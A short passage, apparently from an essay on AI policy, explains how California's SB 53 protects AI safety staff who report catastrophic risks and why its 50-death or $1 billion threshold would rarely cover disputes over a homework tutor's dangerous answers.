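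The most useful part of SB 53 for safety staff may be its protection for people who assess and manage severe risks. A company can't punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power over them, that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

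At the AI company, this would give each of the six specialists a way to reach the board that no product head could block. It wouldn't help with most of their disputes, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A homework tutor that gives nine dangerous answers in 400 will rarely meet that definition.
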